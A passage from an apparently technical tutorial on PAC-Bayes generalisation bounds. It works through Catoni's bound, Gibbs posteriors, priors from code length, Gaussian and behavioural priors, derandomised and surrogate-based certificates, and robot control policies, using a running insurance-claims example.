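| Catoni, λ = 10,000 | 85.0% | 94.2% |
| Catoni, best λ (about 16,500 and 6,400) | 86.1% | 94.5% |

The best λ takes Catoni's bound slightly past the kl form, and a little algebra explains why the two nearly coincide. Abbreviating r(Q) and R(Q) to r and R, we can rearrange Catoni's bound as

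−ln(1 − R(1 − e^(−a))) − a·r ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

The right-hand side does not depend on a, so the most informative a is the one that makes the left-hand side largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(−a) = r(1 − R)/(R(1 − r)). With this value, 1 − R(1 − e^(−a)) simplifies to (1 − R)/(1 − r), and the left-hand side becomes

ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)) + r ln( r(1 − R)/(R(1 − r)) ) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)),

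which is kl(r‖R). So Catoni's bound at its best λ is the kl form with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ).

The insurer can't know this λ beforehand, because it depends on how the chosen policy performs. The kl form in effect covers every λ at once, but this adds ln(2√n). *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* makes a similar comparison between Maurer's bound and one with a parameter fixed in advance. The insurer could instead list several values of λ in advance and divide δ among them. Ten values with equal shares add ln 10, or 2.3 nats, instead of the 5.3 nats from ln(2√n), although the best of the ten may still miss the optimum. Catoni's own grid is the infinite sequence 1, α, α², … for some α > 1, and the value α^k gets a share of 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

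For the insurer, the choice between Catoni's bound and the kl form hardly matters, because 5.3 nats is small compared with 69 or 693. The difference matters more when the sample is small or Q stays close to the prior. In those cases, a learner who can roughly predict how well training will go may do better with a fixed λ. Other choices of φ seem to offer little further gain. Germain, Lacasse, Laviolette and Marchand generalised the proof to any convex function that compares r(Q) with R(Q). Alquier reports that apparently none of these functions gives a smaller bound on average than the kl form would without its ln(2√n) term.

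### The Gibbs posterior

With λ fixed, we can ask which Q gives the best certificate. Both of Catoni's bounds depend on Q only through λr(Q) + KL(Q‖P), and both increase with it, so the best Q is the one that minimises this sum. The identity from the proof of the change-of-measure inequality solves the problem at once. With φ(h) = −λr(h), it reads

λ r(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖G) − ln E_P[exp(−λ r(h))].

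The last term does not depend on Q, and KL(Q‖G) is smallest, at zero, when Q = G. The best posterior is therefore

G(h) = P(h) exp(−λ r(h)) / E_P[exp(−λ r(h))].

This is the Gibbs posterior, named after the distributions used in statistical physics. Empirical risk corresponds to energy, and λ corresponds to inverse temperature. At λ = 0, G is the prior. As λ grows, G concentrates on the policies with the lowest empirical risk. McAllester proved that, for a finite class, a Gibbs posterior also minimises his square-root bound. The λ for this minimiser depends on its own KL divergence, and the bound can have several local minima as λ varies.

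If the insurer sets λ = 10,000, each additional error on the sample divides a policy's weight by e, so making one fewer error offsets a prior weight that is smaller by a factor of e. The model with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and 300 errors then outweighs a model with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ only if the second model makes at least 924 errors.

Bayes' rule has the same form as the Gibbs posterior. It multiplies each policy's prior weight by the likelihood, which is the probability that the policy's model assigns to the observed data, and rescales. If the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability and λ = n, then exp(−λr(h)) is the likelihood and the two posteriors are identical. (That loss can exceed 1, so the bounds above would apply to it only if it were capped.) For yes/no losses, the Gibbs posterior is what a Bayesian would compute if they believed that the assessor departs from the correct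 policy at random, independently on each claim, with probability 1/(1 + e^(λ/n)). At λ = 10,000 that probability is 27%.

A Bayesian's λ follows from a model of how the assessor makes her decisions, and whether the posterior is a rational degree of belief depends on that model and on the prior. The insurer need not believe either, because in the PAC-Bayes setting the learner adjusts λ to get a good certificate, and the certificate holds even if the assessor's departures follow a pattern that no policy in the class can capture. The two approaches can also lead to different values of λ. A Bayesian who assumed a 3% error rate would use λ = 34,800, about twice the value that gives the 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ model its best certificate, and Catoni's bound at that λ certifies 83.5% instead of 86.1%. Alquier adds that if the learner actually uses the Gibbs posterior, a poor λ changes the policy as well as loosening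 the bound.

For a large network, the average in the denominator of G runs over all possible weights and has no closed form. Catoni suggests Monte Carlo methods, which are standard in Bayesian statistics, and Alquier describes searching only among simpler distributions, such as Gaussians. The certificate remains valid for the resulting Q because the theorem covers every Q. The identity above shows that using Q instead of G raises λr(Q) + KL(Q‖P) by exactly KL(Q‖G), and so raises the simpler of Catoni's two bounds by KL(Q‖G)/λ.

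## How the complexity term is computed from a prior

The certificates so far assumed a prior weight, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For a real policy, analysts have to calculate that weight from a prior fixed in advance. They usually do this in one of four ways. They write the policy in a code, put a Gaussian distribution on a network's weights, add up the prior probability of all networks that behave alike, or train the prior on data left out of the bound.

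### Codes and description length

A code assigns each policy a string of bits, its codeword, from which a fixed program called the decoder can rebuild the policy. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the decoder can detect where each codeword ends. For example, the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free code for four policies.

A policy with an L-bit codeword can have a prior weight of 2^(−L). If no codeword is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality guarantees that these weights add up to at most 1, as the bound requires. Each weight is the probability that a series of fair coin tosses, written as 0 for tails and 1 for heads, begins with that codeword. The tosses can't begin with two different codewords, because one would then be the beginning of the other. These outcomes are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most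 1.

The complexity term is therefore L·ln 2, or 0.693 nats per bit, where L is the policy's description length in bits. This limits the insurer's policy to about a kilobyte. With a description of 8,000 bits, the term is 5,545 nats, and 97% agreement on 10,000 claims lets the kl form of the bound certify an accuracy of only 50%. A network with a million 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 kilobytes, so researchers who certify fine-tuned language models encode only the change that fine-tuning made to an existing model, and compress it heavily.

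Shorter codewords give better certificates, so one might want the shortest possible. The Kolmogorov complexity of a policy h, written K(h), is the length of the shortest program that makes a given universal computer output h, where the permitted programs form a prefix-free set. The Solomonoff prior gives each policy a weight proportional to 2^(−K(h)). Lamb and colleagues use this prior to certify safety judges, and Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use it for language models trained by reinforcement learning. According to *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, no computable prefix-free code gives a codeword shorter than K(h) by more than a constant number of bits, and switching to another universal computer changes K(h) by at most a constant. These constants do not depend on the policy, but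 they could easily exceed the 100 bits that describe a small policy.

No program can compute K for every policy. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all policies in order and output the first whose K exceeds a million bits. This second program would contain only the method for computing K, a loop and the number one million, so it would be far shorter than a million bits. (If it were not, a larger number would work.) It would therefore describe the policy in fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the policy's K being more than a million.

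An upper bound on K(h) is enough for the certificate. K(h) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h, and any codeword that decodes to h is such a program, so its length L is at least K(h). Using L·ln 2 may overstate the complexity term, which loosens the bound but leaves it valid. The insurer could also skip Kolmogorov complexity and use the weights 2^(−L) as its prior, which would give the same number.

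*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) bounds the description length by a learner's loss when it predicts each example before training on it, minus the loss of the finished model. The codeword therefore does not have to list the network's weights.

### What the code must include

A compressed file is not yet a prefix-free codeword, because the bits of one file may be the beginning of another. The usual remedy is to state the file's length first. Lamb and colleagues write the length in the Elias δ code, which takes

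⌊log₂ L⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ L⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 bits,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. That comes to 11 bits for a 100-bit file and 16 for a 1,000-bit file. Zhu and colleagues instead add 2·ln L nats, equivalent to about 13 and 20 bits. If the insurer's 100-bit policy needs an 11-bit header, its certificate from the kl form falls from 94.4% to 94.2%. A format in which every file has the same length needs no header.

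The file must also contain any other choice the learner made by looking at the sample, if the decoder needs it. Lamb and colleagues count the bits for the compressed weights, the scale factors that turn them back into real numbers, and the random seed. Choosing the best of K configurations, such as different numbers of bits per weight, adds another log₂ K bits, rounded up, so searching a thousand configurations adds only 10 bits. Anything the analyst fixed before drawing the sample, even a base model with billions of weights, belongs to the decoder and adds no bits. Likewise, a prompt written beforehand adds none, but a prompt the learner picked because it scored well on the sample must go into the file.

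The weakness of this method is that the complexity term depends on how a policy is written rather than on what it does. Two files that differ only in a bit that never affects a decision describe the same policy, but the code still splits the prior probability between them.

### Gaussian priors on network weights

For real-valued network weights, a common choice is a Gaussian prior with centre w₀ and the same standard deviation σ₀ for every weight. The centre may be zero or the weights at which training starts. The posterior is a Gaussian around the trained weights w with standard deviation s, so the policy adds fresh random noise to its weights before each decision. With d weights, the divergence is

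KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ₀²) + (d/2)·( s²/σ₀² − 1 − ln(s²/σ₀²) ),

where ‖w − w₀‖² is the sum of the squared distances that the weights have moved. If s equals σ₀, the second part is zero.

Suppose training moves each of a million weights by 0.01, and both standard deviations are 0.1. The squared distance is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, and dividing it by 2 × 0.01 gives 5,000 nats. On 10,000 claims, the penalty in the square-root form is about √(5,000/20,000) = 0.5. The kl form is slightly tighter and certifies 53% agreement with the assessor if the noisy policy agrees on 97% of the 10,000 claims.

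That condition is hard to meet, because the noise on each weight is ten times as large as the change from training. If the network performs well only with noise of 0.01 or less, the insurer can reduce s to 0.01 and keep σ₀ at 0.1, but the second part of the formula then raises the complexity term to 1.8 million nats. Reducing both to 0.01 gives 500,000 nats, and the bound is vacuous in either case.

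A Gaussian prior therefore gives a good certificate only if training ends in a flat region, where sizeable changes to the weights barely affect the error. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) add in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* that flatness is not enough, because the penalty also grows with distance from the prior's centre.

The analyst must fix σ₀ in advance or add a penalty to the complexity term for choosing it later. As with Catoni's λ, picking the best of ten values listed beforehand adds 2.3 nats. *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) traces the first non-vacuous guarantee for a deep network to Dziugaite and Roy (2017), who used a union bound to account for choosing their prior with the help of the data. Dziugaite and Roy also searched a large family of Gaussians for the posterior that minimised the bound.

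The distance between two networks' weights can be a poor measure of how differently they behave. Reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves every decision unchanged. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, and a prior centred at zero gives them all the same density. The complexity term can therefore be up to ln(100!), or about 364 nats, larger for a posterior concentrated around one ordering than for one spread evenly over all of them, even though the choice of ordering affects no decision.

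In *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026) separate this waste from the rest of the complexity term by proving that KL(Q‖P) is the sum of two parts. The first is the divergence between the distributions over behaviours that Q and P produce. The second is the average, over behaviours, of the divergence between how Q and P spread their probability over the weight settings that produce each behaviour. Only the first part is relevant to risk. The second is never negative, and it is zero if Q spreads its probability over equivalent settings in the same proportions as P.

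### Priors over behaviour

The analyst can put the prior on behaviours directly, so that the complexity term doesn't penalise differences between weight settings that leave behaviour unchanged. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines the prior probability of a behaviour as the total probability of all weight settings that produce it, which is the chance that an untrained network with random weights behaves that way.

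For small quantised networks, whose weights take only a few values, this total is a finite sum. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, call each complete version of a network an implementation. If the prior is uniform over 2^B implementations and N of them have the same loss on every input, specifying that shared behaviour takes B − log₂ N bits instead of B. They checked all 19,683 three-by-three matrices with entries −1, 0 or 1, each at two levels of numerical precision, on all 125 possible inputs. Specifying an implementation's behaviour took 11.9 bits, compared with 15.3 for the implementation itself.

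Nobody can enumerate every equivalent implementation of a large network, but a partial count still gives a valid bound, because missing some only overstates the complexity term. The implementations must be equivalent as whole networks. In most networks, changing one layer alters the inputs to the next, so the analyst can't add up reductions found layer by layer. If the analyst has compared the implementations only on the sample, they may differ on new inputs, so Eamaz and Soltanalian require a further test on fresh inputs before certifying a single implementation. If the implementations agree on 1,000 fresh inputs, this adds 0.3 percentage points to the error bound at 95% confidence.

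The analyst can go further and pool all policies that make no mistakes on the sample, even if they behave differently elsewhere. Let F be their total prior probability. If the posterior is the prior restricted to these policies, the complexity term is ln(1/F). Valle-Pérez and Louis prove a bound for a single policy h drawn from this posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, and at least 1 − γ over the draw of h,

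−ln(1 − R(h)) < ( ln(1/F) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1).

Suppose a network with random weights has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ of matching the assessor on all 10,000 claims. The complexity term is then 461 nats, and with δ = γ = 0.05 the policy's error rate is at most 4.6%. A prior that gave every pattern of answers the same probability would reduce the probability of a match to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the bound would be 50%, the same as the error rate of random guessing. So a prior over behaviour helps only if the network's design makes the correct answers much more likely than most other patterns.

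Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured such a preference on a very small problem. The inputs were the 128 strings of seven bits, which allow about 3 × 10³⁸ yes/no functions. They drew 100 million random weight settings for a ten-layer network and recorded which functions the network computed. Functions whose list of 128 answers compresses well were far more common than the rest. In one version of the network, this preference almost offset the effect of there being many more complex functions than simple ones.

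They then trained networks to fit 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks more strongly biased towards simple functions made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but all the networks did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among all functions fitting the 64 training inputs did no better than chance.

### Estimating the prior probability of a good fit

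Counting random networks works only on toy problems, because an event of probability 10⁻²⁰⁰ is too rare to observe by sampling. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead approximate the random network with a Gaussian process, because its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution as its layers get wider. They calculate the covariances from a formula if the network is simple, and otherwise estimate them from the outputs of many randomly initialised copies. F is then the probability that all n outputs have the correct sign. This probability has no convenient formula, so they approximate it with expectation propagation.

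In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 network architectures and five image datasets, the resulting bounds were non-vacuous and tracked the true error as the data changed. But Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge that expectation propagation seems to introduce systematic errors, so the result is only an estimate of a bound and doesn't guarantee a limit on the true error.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the prior probability of a neighbourhood of one trained network. They move away from the trained weights in random directions, measure how far they can go before the network's outputs change noticeably, and convert these distances into a volume. The simplest version of this method nearly always underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because most of the volume lies in rare directions along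 which the outputs change very slowly. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample such directions more often and correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

Underestimating the volume is at least safe, because it overstates the complexity term. The estimate is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a one in twenty chance of being 20 or more times the true volume. But the resulting complexity terms are enormous. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10 to the power 360 million. That is about 830 million nats, or 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights, so storing the weights in an ordinary file at 32 bits each would give a smaller complexity term.

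The bound for fitting policies also assumes that the policy is drawn at random from all those that fit, whereas real networks are trained by gradient descent. Better estimates of F would not fix this weakness. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two methods by training between 10,000 and a million copies of a network in each experiment and counting how often each pattern of test answers appeared. These frequencies correlated strongly with estimates for random networks that fit the sample, although the choice of training method also had smaller effects.

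*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) describes a case where the approximation fails. When deliberately mislabelled examples are added to the training data, training can find a network that still fits the original sample but does much worse on new inputs. F and the bound stay the same, even though the true error has risen.

### Priors trained on part of the data

All these priors must be chosen without using the sample, and a badly placed one can add thousands of nats to the complexity term. According to *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025), Ambroladze and colleagues proposed in 2006 to split the data in two, train the prior on one part, and evaluate the bound on the other. The posterior may use both parts, but the empirical risk r(Q) and the sample size n in the bound must come from the part not used to train the prior.

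Suppose the insurer trains a network on 5,000 claims and centres a Gaussian prior on the result. It then continues training on all 10,000, which moves each of the million weights by a further 0.001. With standard deviations of 0.1, the complexity term falls from 5,000 nats to 50. The bound now uses only the other 5,000 claims, and halving n doubles each nat's contribution, but there are far fewer nats. If the noisy policy agrees with the assessor on 97% of those claims, the kl form certifies an accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 53% before.

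Picard-Weibel and colleagues report that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used such splits in 2021 to obtain what were then the tightest guarantees on the MNIST and CIFAR image collections, and that others improved on these guarantees a year later. They also point out a weakness of the method, which is that the prior must already do well on the second part of the data and the posterior often barely moves from it. The resulting bound is usually close to the one obtained by training on the first part alone and using the second as an ordinary test set.

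The insurer can also use each half of the data both to train a prior and to evaluate the posterior built on the other half's prior. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) describes a certificate of this kind, with a bound that covers any weighted mixture of the two posteriors. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) applies this idea to policies that decide by a vote, using each half to train the voters as well as the prior.

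A recursive method by Wu and colleagues splits the data into several parts and trains a chain of distributions Q₁, Q₂ and so on, each serving as the prior for the next. It relies on the identity

R(Q₂) = [ R(Q₂) − γR(Q₁) ] + γR(Q₁),

where γ is a number fixed without the data used to evaluate the bracket. One PAC-Bayes bound limits R(Q₁), using a prior that has seen no data and the whole sample. Another limits the bracket, using Q₁ as the prior and only the parts that Q₁ has not seen. Longer chains repeat the step. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* explains, this works because each posterior may depend on all the data, even though its prior may not.

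### The independence rule

In all four methods, conditional on the prior, the contexts used to compute r(Q) must be n independent draws from the distribution to which R(Q) refers. This requirement applies to everything that defines the prior, including the decoder, the list of candidates, the standard deviation σ₀, the network's design and any base model.

Lamb and colleagues stress that the prior must be independent of the sample but may depend on the distribution. A base model trained on millions of other insurance claims is therefore allowed, and it helps because a short codeword may be enough to adapt it to this assessor.

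The proof of the general theorem relies on the rule that the prior must not depend on the sample when it exchanges the average over samples with the average over policies drawn from the prior. If the prior is chosen using the sample, it can put more weight on the policies for which that sample is most misleading. The proof's bound on the average over the prior then no longer holds, and KL(Q‖P) no longer accounts for all the selection.

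Suppose the insurer's base model had the 10,000 claims and the assessor's decisions in its training data. It has memorised them, but it guesses on any other claim. The insurer uses the model unchanged, so the complexity term is zero, and the model makes no mistakes on the sample. The kl form certifies an accuracy of 99.9%, while the true accuracy is 50%. The calculation doesn't reveal the problem, so the analyst has to know where the base model's training data came from. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that their benchmarks were in their base models' training data.

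It is easier to let the evaluation claims influence the prior in small ways, for example by trying five ways of splitting the data and keeping the one with the best certificate. Dividing δ equally among the five splits before computing any of the bounds corrects for this and adds ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, to the complexity term.

The prior can depend on the whole sample if no single context influences it much. Differential privacy makes this requirement precise, and Dziugaite and Roy used it in 2018 to derive bounds with an additional penalty. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe these bounds as non-vacuous but say that they need a great deal of computation and had been tested only on a small synthetic dataset.

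## From a randomised policy to the one that is deployed

The general PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average risk of policies drawn from Q, so its guarantee applies when a new policy is drawn for each context. The insurer's noisy network has a certified accuracy of 93.7% only if it adds fresh Gaussian noise to its weights before every decision. It might then pay one claim and investigate an identical one. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where random variation in predictions would erode trust and violate medical protocols.

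Most users therefore deploy one fixed policy, which the theorem does not cover. With an average error of 6.3%, one policy in sixteen could be wrong on every claim, and the insurer might deploy that one. The network at the centre of Q usually does better than its noisy copies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Majority votes

One remedy is to let the policies vote. For each context, the majority vote gives the answer that has the largest share of Q's weight behind it. This involves no randomness, and the vote's error is at most twice that of the randomised policy. If W is the share of Q that errs on a context, the vote can err there only if W is at least one half, so its loss is at most 2W. Averaging over contexts gives

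R(vote) ≤ 2R(Q).

For the noisy network, this certifies an accuracy of 87.3%.

The factor of two is a worst case, in which exactly half of Q errs whenever the vote errs, and none of it errs otherwise. Leblanc and Germain derive an exact relation for any single policy h. Let a be the average share of Q that errs on the contexts where h is wrong, and b the average share that errs where h is right. Then R(Q) = a·R(h) + b·(1 − R(h)), so if a and b differ,

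R(h) = (R(Q) − b) / (a − b).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, this is the factor-two bound. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.01, an average error of 6.3% would mean an error of only 6.7% for h.

Nobody knows a and b exactly, and estimating them from the sample is valid only if h was chosen beforehand. For a vote among a finite list of policies, Leblanc and Germain instead compute a lower bound on a from the voting weights. Suppose three policies have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The lightest group that can outvote the rest is the second and third policies, with a combined weight of 0.60. Whenever the vote errs, policies with at least 60% of the weight must therefore err, so the factor falls from 2 to about 1.67.

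On the ADULT benchmark, the method certified an error of at most 23.2%, compared with 46.9% for a vote trained and certified with the factor-two bound. Their test errors were similar, at 21.7% and 22.2%. But the method also adjusts the weights after training to tighten the bound, which can make the vote less accurate. On another benchmark, CODRNA, the certified error fell from 40.2% to 24.7% while the test error rose from 12.0% to 23.6%, so a user who cared about accuracy would prefer the vote with the higher certified error.

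The factor-two bound also does not account for the main attraction of voting, that policies with different weaknesses can correct each other. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* describes a bound by Masegosa and colleagues that does. When the vote errs, W² is at least one quarter, so the vote's error is at most four times the average of W². This average is the chance that two policies drawn independently from Q both err on the same context. If every policy errs on 20% of claims and any two err independently, the chance is 4% and the vote errs on at most 16% of claims, compared with 40% from the factor-two bound. If they all err on the same claims, the new bound is 80%, which is worse than the factor-two bound.

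The vote over all noisy copies of a neural network cannot be computed exactly, because there are infinitely many copies. For a linear policy, which decides by the sign of a weighted sum, the vote need not be computed. Gaussian noise is as likely to raise the sum as to lower it, so most noisy copies agree with the policy at the centre, and the factor-two bound applies directly to that policy. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) credits this use of symmetry to Langford and Shawe-Taylor.

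The argument fails for deeper networks. For smooth losses, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, calculate how replacing the randomised policy with the network at the centre of Q affects the bound. The difference between the two policies' losses may be larger on new contexts than on the sample, and they bound the excess using measures of how sharply the network's outputs change as its weights change.

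### Drawing one policy and keeping it

The insurer could also draw a single policy from Q and use it for every claim. A single-draw bound, also called a disintegrated bound, covers this case. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

n·kl(r(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ).

Viallard and colleagues attribute the general form to Rivasplata and colleagues. The general theorem uses the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over Q. This form instead uses the value of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for the policy actually drawn.

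The proof is shorter than that of the general theorem. We multiply exp(n·kl(r(h)‖R(h))) by P(h)/Q(h) and average over draws of h from Q. The factor Q(h) cancels. This leaves an average over the prior P, whose expectation over samples is at most 2√n, as before. Applying Markov's inequality to the sample and the draw jointly completes the proof.

For the insurer's noisy network, the KL divergence is 50 nats. The value for a single draw varies around this with a standard deviation of 10 nats, because the noise can move the weights towards the prior's centre or away from it. If the drawn network agrees with the assessor on 97% of the 5,000 claims used in the bound, the bound certifies an accuracy of 94.0% at 40 nats and 93.3% at 60 nats, both well above the 87.3% for the vote.

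This variation makes the bound difficult to use as a training objective. Viallard and colleagues therefore derive a version with a Rényi divergence, which depends on the whole of Q instead of on one draw. In the insurer's case, this version with order 2 has a complexity term of 100 nats and certifies 91.8%. They expected their version to be looser, but in their experiments it made training more stable and gave better results.

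The guarantee covers only a network drawn at random from Q, so it doesn't apply if the insurer deploys the network at the centre of Q or keeps drawing until it finds one it likes. The insurer can draw ten networks and keep the best if it divides δ by ten, which adds 2.3 nats to the ln(1/δ) term. The procedure that produces Q must also be fixed in advance, whereas the general theorem holds for every Q at once.

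*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* combines drawing with voting. Its posterior is a distribution over sets of voting weights, and the learner draws one set and keeps it. This gives a fixed vote whose certificate doesn't include the factor of two.

### A point mass on a quantised class

If Q puts all its weight on one policy, the randomised policy and the deployed policy are the same. A smooth prior would make the complexity term infinite, so Lamb and colleagues quantise the trained weights of their safety judges and use a prior based on description length. The certificate then applies directly to the judge that screens the outputs.

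This is the simplest solution when a short description is available, but it has two drawbacks. The insurer must deploy the rounded network, which may make more mistakes than the original, and the complexity term is not reduced even though many similar networks would have done equally well.

### Certifying a model through a surrogate

All these methods require the insurer to adapt the deployed policy to the bound by voting, adding noise or rounding. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) leaves the deployed model, called the target, unchanged and compares it with a surrogate, a simpler policy that already has a good certificate.

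Suppose each answer is either right or wrong. If the target f is wrong on a context, then either the surrogate h is wrong too, or the two give different answers. Averaging over contexts gives

R(f) ≤ R(h) + D(f,h),

where D(f,h) is the probability that the two policies disagree on a new context. The first term has a bound from the labelled sample. The second doesn't depend on the correct answers, so the insurer can estimate it from claims that the assessor has never seen.

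Suppose the surrogate is the 100-bit policy with 97% agreement, whose error the kl form limits to 5.6%. The insurer runs both models on 2,000 fresh claims, and they disagree on 40. Both models were fixed before it drew these claims, so the bound on their disagreement needs no complexity term. The exact binomial calculation limits D(f,h) to 2.6% at 95% confidence. The target's error is therefore at most 8.2%, with 90% confidence because each of the two bounds may fail with probability 5%.

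The target can be any size and may have been trained on the labelled sample. But neither model must have been trained on the 2,000 fresh claims, which must come from the same distribution as future claims. In an experiment on MNIST, Bazinet and colleagues found that the bound varied widely with fewer than a thousand unlabelled images and that larger sets improved it only slightly. They suggest using at least one or two thousand.

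Training the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled contexts can reduce disagreement, but it makes the disagreement measured on those contexts too optimistic, just as a policy's error on its own training sample is. Bazinet and colleagues correct for this with another union bound, replacing δ with P(h)δ in the disagreement term as well, so the surrogate's complexity counts twice in the bound. For the 100-bit policy, 40 disagreements in 2,000 would now give a limit of 8.1% instead of 2.6%. Even perfect agreement would give 3.6%, so with only 2,000 claims the insurer would do better not to train the surrogate on them.

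Agreement with the surrogate is useful only if the surrogate is accurate. Two models that have both learned to investigate every claim from one town may agree perfectly, and more unlabelled claims will not reveal the mistake. All the evidence about the assessor's decisions comes from the labelled sample, through the surrogate's bound. If that bound allows a 50% error, perfect agreement guarantees only that the target's error is at most 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

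### Results for image and text models

Bazinet and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network for MNIST and the much larger ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. They set aside about a fifth of the training images to measure disagreement and tried several kinds of surrogate. One was a network trained on a random subset of the labelled images and tested on the rest, which is an ordinary held-out test. Another came from Pick-To-Learn, which also trains on a subset but selects the images itself, and its bound includes a penalty for the size of the selection.

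| Surrogate | Certified error of the target, MNIST | Certified error of the target, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Network with Gaussian noise (PAC-Bayes) | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| *Target's actual test error* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

The better of two earlier bounds that apply to unmodified networks gave 86.55% and 90.58%, while random guessing has an error of 90%. The new certificates are much tighter, but those for CIFAR-10 are still roughly three to ten times the actual error.

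Much of the looseness comes from the disagreement term. On CIFAR-10, the noisy surrogate had a test error of 11.3% and a bound of 14.0%, and disagreement added another 14.1 points. An image that the surrogate gets wrong and the target gets right counts twice, once as the surrogate's error and once as a disagreement. The certificate therefore can't fall below 2R(h) − R(f), about 16.8% here, and will always be poor for a target that is much better than its surrogate, however many images are available.

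For text, the targets were DistilBERT and GPT-2, two fairly small language models fine-tuned to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates were trained to imitate them on the unlabelled reviews, so the certificates include the complexity term twice. There were over 2.7 million unlabelled reviews, enough to keep the effect of this small. Bazinet and colleagues measured performance with the Huber loss, which depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the two labels and cannot exceed 0.18 in their set-up.

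| Model | Surrogate's test loss | Surrogate's bound | Target's test loss | Target's certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.059 |
| GPT-2 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.152 |

Bazinet and colleagues call both certificates non-vacuous because they are below the maximum loss of 0.18. A stricter baseline is a model that gives every review a 50% chance of being positive, which would have a loss of 0.08. DistilBERT's certificate is below 0.08, but GPT-2's is far above it. GPT-2 had the lower actual loss, but its surrogate imitated it poorly. For error rates, they report certificates below 50% for both targets, which is better than guessing.

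The same comparison can bound the accuracy lost by compressing a model. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of both text models to 4 bits, training GPT-2 to account for the rounding, and obtained disagreement bounds of about 2%. Replacing an original model with its 4-bit version therefore raises the error rate by at most about two percentage points. The comparison requires no labels and no certificate for the original or the compressed model, but it does not show how accurate the original was.

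## Robot policies certified on new environments

The claims, images and reviews in the earlier examples each called for a single answer. A robot crossing a room takes hundreds of actions, and each one changes what its sensors detect next. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) showed that the same bounds apply if we treat the whole attempt as one answer.

### A whole attempt as one prediction

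In this set-up, an environment is everything outside the robot that affects an attempt, such as the obstacles in a room or the object on a table. A policy turns sensor readings into motor commands. Running the policy in an environment for a fixed number of steps produces a trajectory, called a rollout. A cost function scores the rollout from 0 to 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

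A policy therefore assigns a trajectory to each environment, just as a classifier assigns a label to each image, and the trajectory's cost is the loss. The proof of the general theorem uses only the losses, so the bound holds however complicated the robot's physics or camera images are. The empirical risk r(Q) becomes the average cost over n training environments, and R(Q) becomes the expected cost in a new one.

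The training environments must be independent draws from the distribution of environments that the robot will face. Majumdar and colleagues also derive a looser bound for test environments from a somewhat different distribution. Each training environment counts as one sample, however many steps the robot takes in it. Bounds computed from the dependent steps of a trajectory, such as the one in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025), need a correction for that dependence.

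The designer must also be able to compute the cost of any policy in every training environment. Recordings of past flights are not enough, because a different policy would have flown somewhere else. Majumdar and colleagues use a simulator, but they note that a real robot could do the trials for a task like grasping, where failures are harmless.

The environment must include all the randomness in an attempt, such as the robot's starting position. If sensor noise or gusts of wind vary between attempts in the same environment, the designer can instead treat them as an extra random part of the policy. This part must be independent of the policy's weights, and the designer must be able to sample it. Its distribution is the same under the prior and the posterior, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence.

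### Training on the bound

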